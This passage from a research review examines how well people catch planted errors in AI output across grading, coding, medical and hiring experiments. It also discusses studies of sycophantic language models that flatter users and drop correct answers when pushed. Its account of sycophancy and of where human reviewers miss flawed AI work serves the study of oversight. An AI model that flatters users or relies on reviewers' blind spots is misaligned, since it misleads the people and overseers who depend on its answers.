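In the past two years, researchers have run similar experiments on people who check AI output. In most of them, the researchers wrote the errors and presented them as an AI system's work. Participants left many errors uncorrected in nearly all of these experiments. The results are less consistent on whether labeling work as AI-generated makes people more lenient. The experiments also provide little evidence of how many errors people miss in a job they are paid and accountable for.

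### The same wrong grade under two labels

To find out whether people are less critical of an AI than of a person, a tester has to show them the same error under both labels. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise, a list marking each answer as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grading system. In half of the cases, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. In the other half, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient.

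The teachers then gave their own grades. A teacher who kept the 5 was three points from the fair grade in either case. The table shows how far the teachers' grades were from the fair grade on average.

| Suggested grade | Colleague's label | AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

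When the suggestion was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for teachers' characteristics such as age and experience. Without this adjustment, it was about 14% larger. In both cases, the label changed the average grade by less than a third of a point.

Teachers left much more of the error in place, whatever the label. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, they ended up 1.38 points away from the fair one, which is 46% of the original error. The list of correct and incorrect answers made the fair grade easy to work out, so few teachers can have lacked the information to correct the harsh one. But every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion and how much from teachers' own ideas about grading.

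For lenient grades, Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels. The interval runs from about a third less remaining error under the AI label to about a fifth more, so the result does not rule out an effect in either direction. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades. A tester who planted only lenient grades would therefore probably have missed the label's effect.

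Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took a harsh grade as a sign that the grader was competent, and calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect. The evidence for this explanation is weak because teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grades, and they rated the AI as less able than a human colleague even when its grade was harsh.

### The effort and reward of correcting an error

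A reviewer who rejects an output often has to do extra work, such as writing a reason or supplying the right answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this discourages corrections. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants judged whether an AI had extracted the right greenhouse-gas figure from each of ten tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and modelled the wrong ones on errors that real language models make.

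To reject a figure, half of the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to type the correct figure. People who had to type missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a fuller statistical analysis found no reliable difference. In signal detection terms, having to type seems to have raised people's threshold for rejecting a figure without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

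Beck and colleagues describe the tendency as weak, and typing one number is a small burden. An overseer who has to write a paragraph or call a supervisor may be more reluctant to reject an output. If rejecting an output takes one click in the test but ten minutes on the job, the test could overstate the catch rate on the job.

About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who thought well of it, but also rejected more correct figures. Overall, the sceptics were more accurate. This is a correlation, because attitudes were measured rather than assigned at random, but it held after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

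The accuracy scores also favoured suspicious people. Beck and colleagues used the first three tables to create a good or bad first impression and scored only the last seven, four of which had errors. Somebody who rejected all seven would have scored 57% without reading anything. In a real stream of outputs where 4% are wrong, suspicious people's extra false alarms could easily outnumber the extra errors they caught.

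Two other changes, varying the first impression and offering a bonus for accuracy, had no meaningful effect. People did about equally well on the last seven tables whether the first three figures had all been right or all wrong. But the bonus was only £0.75 and went only to the most accurate 10%, which averages 7.5 pence per person on top of a £1.95 fee, so the result is poor evidence about what a substantial financial incentive would do. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may already have been trying their best at a task some of them found too hard.

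### Confident approval of faulty code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked what people did between receiving a flawed output and approving it. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. Each person got two pieces of correct code, two with a visible failure and two with a silent defect. Code with a silent defect broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions.

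Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28, or 39%. Most of the others had not simply trusted the automatic checks. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant also did something else to examine the code, such as running it on an example or asking the agent to look for mistakes. The researchers traced where these efforts failed:

- In 6 cases, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone.
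- In 23 cases, the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again.
- In 5 cases, the participant tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered.
- In 5 cases, the participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.
- In 4 cases, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. To catch the error, a participant had to think of the right test, run it and understand the result. A record that a participant had run tests would not show whether they had done all of this.

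Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where the defect remained, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but fixing a defect itself takes time.

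Asking people how thoroughly they had checked the code was somewhat more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were useful for comparing one person's tasks but not for comparing different people, so an organisation would learn little by ranking its reviewers on how careful they said they were.

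### How much the choice of error matters

The overall success rate was 39%, but rates differed greatly between tasks. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task described above but only 8% in a task called "Conflicts". Each rate comes from only about a dozen attempts, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

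Dissanayake and colleagues did not expect this difference in difficulty. It had not shown up when they tried out the study on six people, which was too few to reveal it reliably because each person could meet only a couple of silent defects. A tester who wants to know how hard a planted error is needs to try it on more than six people.

The type of error mattered in the greenhouse-gas task as well. People caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what to count, and they had to understand those rules to recognise these errors. There were few tables for each type of error, so some of the difference may be due to the particular tables.

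Clean items can vary just as much in difficulty. One of the correct figures came from a table by the technology company BlackBerry, and to accept it, participants had to understand two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% accepted it, and the other 79% of responses counted as false alarms, although most of these participants were probably confused by the accounting rather than especially strict. If a test has only three clean items, one like this can raise the measured false-alarm rate by more than 20 percentage points.

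How hard an error is to find also depends on how much the evaluator can see. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) planted errors in research done by AI agents. Some reviewers received only the finished paper and its code, while others could also question an "audit agent", an AI system with access to the full record of the work. The second group reported findings that matched planted errors at nine times the rate of the first. The ratio alone does not show how well either group did, since 1% versus 9% and 10% versus 90% would both produce it. But it suggests that some low catch rates reflect the information reviewers have more than how hard they try.

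### Errors that put people on guard

Planting an error can change how carefully people check the next item. In the programming study, the visible failures made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment pointing to the problem. Overall, these failures didn't seem to make participants more careful afterwards, although Dissanayake and colleagues had expected them to. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it.

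But the order of the tasks may have mattered. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came right after the visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. (The overall figure of 40% implies 13 of 24, not 12, a minor difference.) Dissanayake and colleagues think that a visible failure may briefly make people more careful and that one success is enough to relax them again.

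This comparison is very small. The 11 attempts came from six people, and the 95% interval around the 9% runs from below 1% to about 41%. The difference between 12 of 24 and 1 of 11 has a p-value of 0.03 by Fisher's exact test, but it would have been 0.14 if the six people had fixed one more defect in total. The two groups also had a different mix of tasks, which matters a lot because some tasks were nine times as hard as others. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for each task's average difficulty, but those averages are rough because each task had only about a dozen attempts.

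People fell to 9%, below the 39% they managed before any failure. If the effect of the failure had merely worn off, they should have returned to 39%. Perhaps correct code straight after a failure is especially reassuring because it suggests that the agent has recovered. With only six participants, the drop below 39% may also be due to chance.

The study offers better evidence that feedback makes people more alert. After the first three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had been wrong. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do any extra checking, but they aimed their checks better and were better at recognising the defects. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks, said the result "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also explain part of the improvement,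 since everyone had had three tasks to get used to the agent.

A catch rate therefore depends partly on what evaluators have just seen. An obvious planted error may help them catch a subtle one that follows, and if they learn their results, they may start to look for traps. The test then measures how well people catch errors when they are on guard, which they are not for most natural errors. A tester could check for this by varying the order of the items and comparing catch rates early and late in the test.

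Telling people that an AI can make errors can have a similar effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which some participants were told that the AI system helping them with a classification task could make errors. Afterwards, 93% of them reported having noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't told. These figures are self-reports, not counts of errors caught, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. General disclaimers may do less. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 186 medical students.

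### Medical students and doctors given wrong advice

In medicine, missing an AI system's error may harm a patient. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital placements. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions like those in the American medical licensing exam. One group of 37 received no explanations, another received correct explanations from an AI, and the third received misleading ones that the researchers had made plausible, often by drawing false conclusions from true premises.

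According to AACE Endocrine AI, a news site for endocrinologists, the students without explanations answered 21% of the questions correctly. Those with correct explanations got 23%, and those with misleading ones got 9%. In the group with misleading explanations, 70% of the wrong answers were the ones the explanation supported, compared with 25% in the group without explanations.

The result shows that a convincing explanation can mislead people who don't know the answer, but it is less useful as a measure of oversight. Questions of this kind usually have five options, so a student who guessed would get about 20% right. The group without help did hardly better, which means most students had little knowledge to check the AI against. Correct explanations also barely helped, which is puzzling. About 64% of all answers in the misled group followed the explanation to the wrong option, yet only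 23% of answers in the other group were right after a correct explanation. If both kinds of explanation had pointed equally clearly to an answer, students who trusted them should have done far better with the correct ones.

Both correct and misleading explanations also raised students' confidence, from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students in the misled group were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. As in the programming study, a supervisor could not have used confidence to decide which answers to check again.

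*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

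Doctors with error-free advice gave the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose advice included planted errors. These averages cover all six cases, although only three had bad advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it must have been right in about 62% of the altered ones, and wrong about four times as often as with good advice.

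The 62% doesn't exactly measure how often doctors caught the errors, because a doctor could reach the right diagnosis without opening the recommendation. The comparison group also received correct AI advice, so part of the gap between the groups may come from losing that help rather than from being misled by the errors. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

A later trial using some of the same methods suggests that doctors do better when they have a cue about where to look for errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw information on ChatGPT's general performance and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other AI models' ratings of the recommendation's accuracy.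 Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (interval 1.4 to 13.9). How well this works elsewhere depends on whether the other models recognise the errors, because a wrong recommendation would get a green light if the models shared a blind spot.

Studies differ on whether wrong AI answers mislead doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which laypeople's diagnostic accuracy fell by about 21% when an AI gave a wrong answer with an explanation, while doctors' accuracy held steady. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions,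 the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

Experience helped doctors in both studies, but it protected them completely in only one. The tasks, the errors and the way the AI presented its advice all differed, and any of these could explain the gap. A tester would be unwise to assume that a profession has a typical catch rate.

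### A scoring fault in child-welfare screening

Natural errors in a working system can show whether people also miss this many errors on the job, but researchers rarely learn which outputs were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where they could. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer model gives them a risk score for each report, and they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate those with the highest scores.

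After the county introduced the tool, an accidental technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of the inputs to its scores, so staff sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the displayed scores and the staff's decisions.

The staff's decisions changed when the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This result is more encouraging than most of the laboratory results, and it differs from the greenhouse-gas experiment, where just having to type a number made people less willing to correct the AI. A screener who believes a child is in danger, or a family faces a needless investigation, has a much better reason to make the extra effort than the participants in that experiment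 had.

The screeners also had information that the model did not, because they had heard what the caller alleged and could look into a family's history themselves. Many may have formed their own opinion and disagreed with the score without suspecting a fault. That still protects families from a wrong score, but it would not help when an AI system's output is the reviewer's only source of information.

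The fault did not occur at random, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the staff's decisions. A screener who went against a miscalculated score was closer to the correct score, but even a correct score is only a prediction and does not necessarily indicate what was best for the child. For the same reason, the study does not provide a catch rate comparable to the 39% for silent defects.

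*A large language model for complex cardiology care* provides some similar evidence from medicine. Cardiologists worked with a real AI system and reported clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up information, in 6.5% of its responses. The paper concludes that cardiologists identify most hallucinations when they oversee the system, but the 6.5% excludes any hallucinations they missed.

### Do laboratory catch rates carry over to paid work?

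Some features of these experiments probably make people look worse than they would at work. Missing an error harmed no child, patient or customer, and nobody would hold participants responsible for it. One programmer said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a serious one more. The teachers' reward for taking part was a €0.50 donation to charity. Participants also often lacked the knowledge or independent information that a professional would have. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) describe the trial with medical students as artificial test-taking without the supervision that students have on a ward.

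Other features of the experiments probably make people look better at catching errors than they would be in practice. Errors were more common than in most systems that a company would consider ready to use, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The planted errors affected four of the seven scored figures in the greenhouse-gas task, half of the misled doctors' cases, and two out of every three programs. The experiments were also short, and participants knew that researchers were watching. They reviewed a handful of items, while an overseer may review hundreds in a week with a queue building up.

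These differences work in opposite directions, and no experiment here measured how large they are, so the catch rate in real work could be higher or lower than in the laboratory. Rates also vary so much within single experiments, from 8% to 75% for the same programmers, that it isn't clear which one a company would apply to real work.

Comparisons between conditions are safer to apply to real offices than these absolute rates. Rule-based errors will probably be harder to catch than wrong digits there too, and reviewers' confidence will probably be a poor sign of whether they have missed something. The effect of extra effort is less certain to carry over, because the child-welfare staff went against wrong scores when it meant asking a supervisor. Only a test in a busy reviewer's own workplace could show whether that reviewer, with less at stake, would do the same.

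## When the flawed AI output suits the evaluator

In the manuscript experiments, reviewers were usually more lenient when they liked a paper's conclusion. Most experiments with planted AI errors don't test for this, since the errors involve details few people care about, such as which year a company's emissions figure comes from. Several studies have found that people accept AI advice more readily when it matches what they already think. Hardly anyone has directly tested whether wanting a conclusion to be true makes people approve more flawed AI outputs, so that effect is much less certain.

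### Advice that matches a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

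The score and the written assessments always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment. Few participants followed the score by dismissing her. Among 605 members of the public, 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the consultants' score, so this first experiment showed no sign of automation bias.

A second experiment varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw "El Amrani", which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the teacher when the surname was Moroccan and 8.6% did so when it was Dutch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more when it matches a stereotype.

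The evidence for it is weak. The gap is about 47 people against 35, and it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which ignores differences in the unexpected direction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc registered their prediction in advance, which makes a one-sided test defensible, but the two-sided p-value is 0.083.

They then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, including 1,203 of Dutch descent, and the pattern reversed. The table shows the share of participants who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

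| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2020 | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, 2020 | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, 2021 | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, 2021 | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that members of the public adhered selectively to both human and algorithmic advice, because the effect of the name did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.147). But nearly all of the effect came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was one percentage point (95% interval about −5 to 7). The experiment gives no reason to think that algorithms make selective adherence worse, but it is poor evidence that selective adherence occurs with algorithms.

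The teacher named El Amrani always had the lowest score, so no participant saw her with a good score or with no score. The design therefore cannot rule out that some participants were more likely to dismiss her whatever the advice, which would be discrimination but unrelated to how they treated the score. The score was also not clearly wrong. Participants who believed it was 95% accurate had a reason to follow it, so the experiment measured how much people relied on disputed advice, not how many errors they caught.

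Records of real decisions offer some support for selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study by Stevenson of criminal cases in Kentucky, where judges received risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. The judges were more likely to override low scores for black defendants than similar scores for white defendants. However, the judges also knew facts about each case that were not in the score, and some of these may have differed between the two groups.

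### Did a scandal make civil servants more careful?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants behaved differently because of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk when it selected benefit claims for closer checks. Officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those with a migration background, and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, the month before the civil servants answered the survey.

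The difference between the two groups is probably real. The odds ratio for the Moroccan name was 1.50 among the public and 0.57 among the civil servants, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in 100. The timing fits the scandal well, and a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the survey asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

But the experiments differed in other ways besides the scandal. The civil servants were older and more often male, and more of them had higher education. A government-owned research programme had recruited them, so they may have been more anxious than the public to avoid looking prejudiced, even though the survey was anonymous. The lowest-scoring teacher also had the best written assessment in every civil servant's version, but only in some of the public's versions. This last difference probably matters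 little, because the effect among the public was similar either way.

The article's one check on the role of awareness concerns trust in algorithms. Overall, 4.8% of civil servants followed the algorithm and 8.6% followed the consultants. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the figures were 6.9% and 8.8%, and the difference was no longer significant. This fits the idea that the scandal made people distrust algorithms, but the support is weak because the remaining gap is in the same direction and 498 people are too few to distinguish a gap of two points from one of four.

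The article's main text reports no such check for the teacher's name. If the scandal explains the reversal, civil servants who mentioned it should have been the most reluctant to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, and those who knew little about it should have looked more like the public. Even that comparison could not show whether the scandal had changed how civil servants made decisions or only what they were willing to say in a survey. It would help to repeat the experiment with similar civil servants years later and to compare civil servants' decisions on real files before and after the scandal.

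Until somebody does this, the explanation is plausible but untested. It matters because combining the two experiments gives dismissal rates of 8.4% for the Dutch name and 7.8% for the Moroccan one, which shows no selective adherence. Setting the second group aside is justified only if the scandal suppressed the effect in that group.

### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

The European Commission ran a larger experiment with professionals in 2023, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and they chose between pairs of applicants. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done two tasks. They added up numbers for five minutes in one task, and received money and decided how much to repay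 in the other. The professionals earned more if they hired people who had done more sums or lent to people who had repaid more.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

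The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They favoured women when they had no AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

However, the professionals did not follow either AI very closely. They picked the applicant it favoured only about 55% of the time, even when the grades differed widely, compared with 50% expected by chance. Because they relied on the AI so little, the two versions could not have affected their choices very differently. Following the advice would also have earned most professionals significantly more than their own choices did, whichever AI they had. Anyone who knowingly followed the generic AI may therefore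 have put profit before fairness, rather than failed to see the bias. In follow-up interviews, professionals said their role was to represent their employer's perspective, and they were unwilling to challenge company guidelines.

Accounts of the study differ on whether people favoured advice that suited them. In an early conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues wrote that decision-makers tended to endorse suggestions that matched their discriminatory preferences, especially those that favoured candidates like themselves. In the published paper, they report that choices were equally responsive to people's preferences with and without an AI. But they also write in the conclusion that the professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched theirs.

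A recruiter can follow congenial advice much more often than uncongenial advice even when both have the same influence. Suppose a recruiter picks the man in 60% of pairs of one man and one woman without any advice, and a recommendation raises the chance of picking the recommended applicant by five percentage points. The recruiter then follows the AI 65% of the time when it recommends the man and 45% of the time when it recommends the woman. This gap comes from the recruiter's existing preference, which the AI has not strengthened.

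The published result better shows what the AI changed, because it uses the group without AI as a comparison. It is evidence against the idea that AI advice gives people an excuse to act on their prejudices. It is less reassuring about oversight, because the recruiter in the example would still let through more bad recommendations favouring men than favouring women. An auditor who recorded only how often people followed the AI would see this gap but could not tell whether the AI had contributed to it.

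### Why raters may reward agreement

The professionals chose between applicants, but raters often choose between AI answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training a model on their choices can make it sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, define sycophancy as a tendency to fit answers to what the user believes or seems to believe, which often makes the answers less truthful. Many researchers also count flattery as sycophancy.

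A common training method gives each answer a score, *r*, chosen so that the scores predict which of two answers raters will prefer:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose raters prefer the answer that agrees with them in 60% of pairs that are otherwise equal. Agreement then adds about 0.41 to the log-odds that they choose an answer. If raters can see which answer is correct and choose it 80% of the time, correctness adds about 1.39. If the two effects are additive, raters choose a wrong answer that agrees with them over a correct one that disagrees only 27% of the time. If they cannot tell which answer is correct, correctness adds nothing, and they choose the wrong answer 60% of the time. Training on these choices would therefore reward agreement most on questions where raters are worst at spotting errors.

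In 2023, Sharma and colleagues showed that language models could abandon correct answers when users challenged them, and that human preference data could favour responses that agreed with the user even when those responses were no more truthful. The models they studied are now old, but the problem persists.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created several assistants from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its instructions. An "objective" assistant had to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. A mildly sycophantic one had to be supportive and criticise gently, and a strongly sycophantic one had to agree even when the user was wrong. The default assistant had no special instructions.

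On ordinary exam-style questions, all four assistants were right 53% to 54% of the time. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective assistant ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default one 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the assistants, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective assistant about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than each of the others for respect and about 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less than the default. A company that used these ratings to choose between the objective and default assistants would pick the default, which gave in more easily to wrong arguments.

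However, the openly sycophantic assistants did not get significantly better ratings than the default. In earlier studies cited by Batista and Griffiths, by contrast, users rated sycophantic responses more highly or trusted sycophantic models more. Naveed and Fain suggest that the default may already have been agreeable enough. The default matched users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in three sets of test questions. When the researchers gave it the same personal dispute from each side, it told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 392 of 1,591 cases, or about 25%.

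That last test gave matched versions to the AI instead of to people. It shows how a model can produce flaws that suit the evaluator without anyone planting them. Two people in the same quarrel could each get a verdict that suited them, and at least one of those verdicts would often be questionable.

But liking an assistant is different from approving a particular flawed output. Someone may find an assistant pleasant and still reject a false claim it makes. Naveed and Fain's participants rated whole conversations about matters of opinion, while the accuracy figures came from factual questions that no participant saw. The ratings therefore don't measure how often people catch flaws, congenial or otherwise. The instructions changed the assistants' tone as well as how often they agreed, so people may have disliked the objective assistant's tone more than its disagreement. In a second task, 198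 people used the assistants to improve their emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly.

Sycophancy can also mislead people who have no preferred conclusion. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers were even. Each person stated a guess and received more examples from an AI. If the AI picks only examples that fit a guess such as "the numbers go up by two", even a perfectly rational person who assumes they are a fair sample will grow more confident in the wrong rule. Of the people who used an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random examples.

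A high approval rate for AI outputs that suit the evaluators does not prove that they are lenient. If the AI has selected evidence to suit the user, the evaluator may be judging that evidence fairly. Matched versions avoid this problem because the tester, not the AI, decides what evidence each version contains.

### The closest direct evidence

The most informative test would pair both flawed and sound AI outputs with both welcome and unwelcome conclusions, as Koehler did with reports on telepathy. A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that did this with matched versions of AI outputs.

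Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, come closest to testing this. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. In one part of the study, each person gave a first answer, discussed the claim with an AI adviser and then answered again. The adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half the time and could agree or disagree with the person's first answer.

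In the table below, calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper, the adviser's position is the item under review, and a final answer against it counts as a rejection. As in the section on estimation, *d′* measures how well people told false positions from true ones, and a higher *k* means they were more reluctant to reject.

| Adviser's position | False positions rejected | True positions rejected | *d′* | *k* |
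|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as first answer | 17 of 90 (18.9%) | 14 of 135 (10.4%) | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| Opposite of first answer | 69 of 140 (49.3%) | 21 of 83 (25.3%) | 0.65 | 0.34 |

People rejected far fewer false positions when the adviser agreed with their first answer, but they also rejected fewer true ones. The difference in *d′* could easily be due to chance (interval about −0.3 to 0.8). The difference in *k* is clearer, at 0.73 (interval about 0.5 to 1.0). Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because the same 68 people made all 448 judgements. People therefore seem to have been more reluctant to reject positions that matched their first answer, but not clearly worse at telling true positions from false ones.

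The 30-point gap in catch rates does not measure the size of the congeniality effect. Because the position was false, people whose first answer it matched had got the claim wrong, and people whose first answer it contradicted had got it right. The second group may simply have known more.

People could also produce a gap by sticking to their first answers, without being lenient toward the AI. If everyone had ignored the adviser, they would have rejected every position that differed from their first answer and none that matched it. But people changed their minds in about 60% of the sessions where the adviser disagreed with them. In 140 sessions, they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, and in 71 of those they ended up with the wrong one.

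A participant's first answer may be a guess rather than a conclusion they want to be true. Participants' general views on COVID-19 would better measure what suited them, but the paper's table sorts the adviser's positions by whether they matched the first answer, not by which camp those positions favoured. The table does show that sceptics rejected more false positions than people with mainstream views, both when the adviser agreed with their first answer (28% against 9%) and when it disagreed (61% against 40%). Sceptics rejected only slightly more true positions.

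Experts may show the same tendency. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists gave more weight to an AI's advice when it matched their own mistaken first judgement, and were more confident in the result. This is a serious problem for a hospital that relies on either to correct the other, because neither helps when both make the same mistake. But a pathologist who has misread a slide doesn't necessarily want the diagnosis to be true, so this too is evidence about prior judgements more than about preferences. The tendency also isn't obviously specific to AI. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which advice that agreed with people's first judgement raised their certainty more, and people who took the advice used it similarly whether it came from an AI or from peers.

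Two studies from 2026 collected some of the data needed for this comparison but did not report it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 80 people discussed unfamiliar scientific topics with a single AI adviser. Their accuracy barely changed, from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The results do not separate true advice from false, so they cannot show whether people were more likely to accept false advice that matched their beliefs.

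He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, used real AI errors instead of planted ones. They had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots set up to lean left or right. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale. When a chatbot wrongly called a false headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points. How close people felt to the chatbot politically made little difference overall, but the study does not report whether they were more likely to believe a wrong verdict when it suited their own side.

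Political preferences did affect which chatbot participants chose before the checking began. When they could pick, 89% of liberals took the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives took the right-leaning one. A test that assigns every evaluator the same AI outputs would miss this selection. People who treat welcome and unwelcome errors alike may still see more of the welcome ones if they chose an AI that tends to agree with them.

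## Planted items in routine work

Most of the experiments described so far tested people once, with little at stake. Airports, laboratories and companies that buy labelled data mix test items into real work all year round. Employers also send their staff fake phishing e-mails, which sometimes makes staff trust them less. These programmes show how planted items work on paid staff who have other work waiting and may lose pay or duties over a poor score.

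### Fictional threats in real luggage

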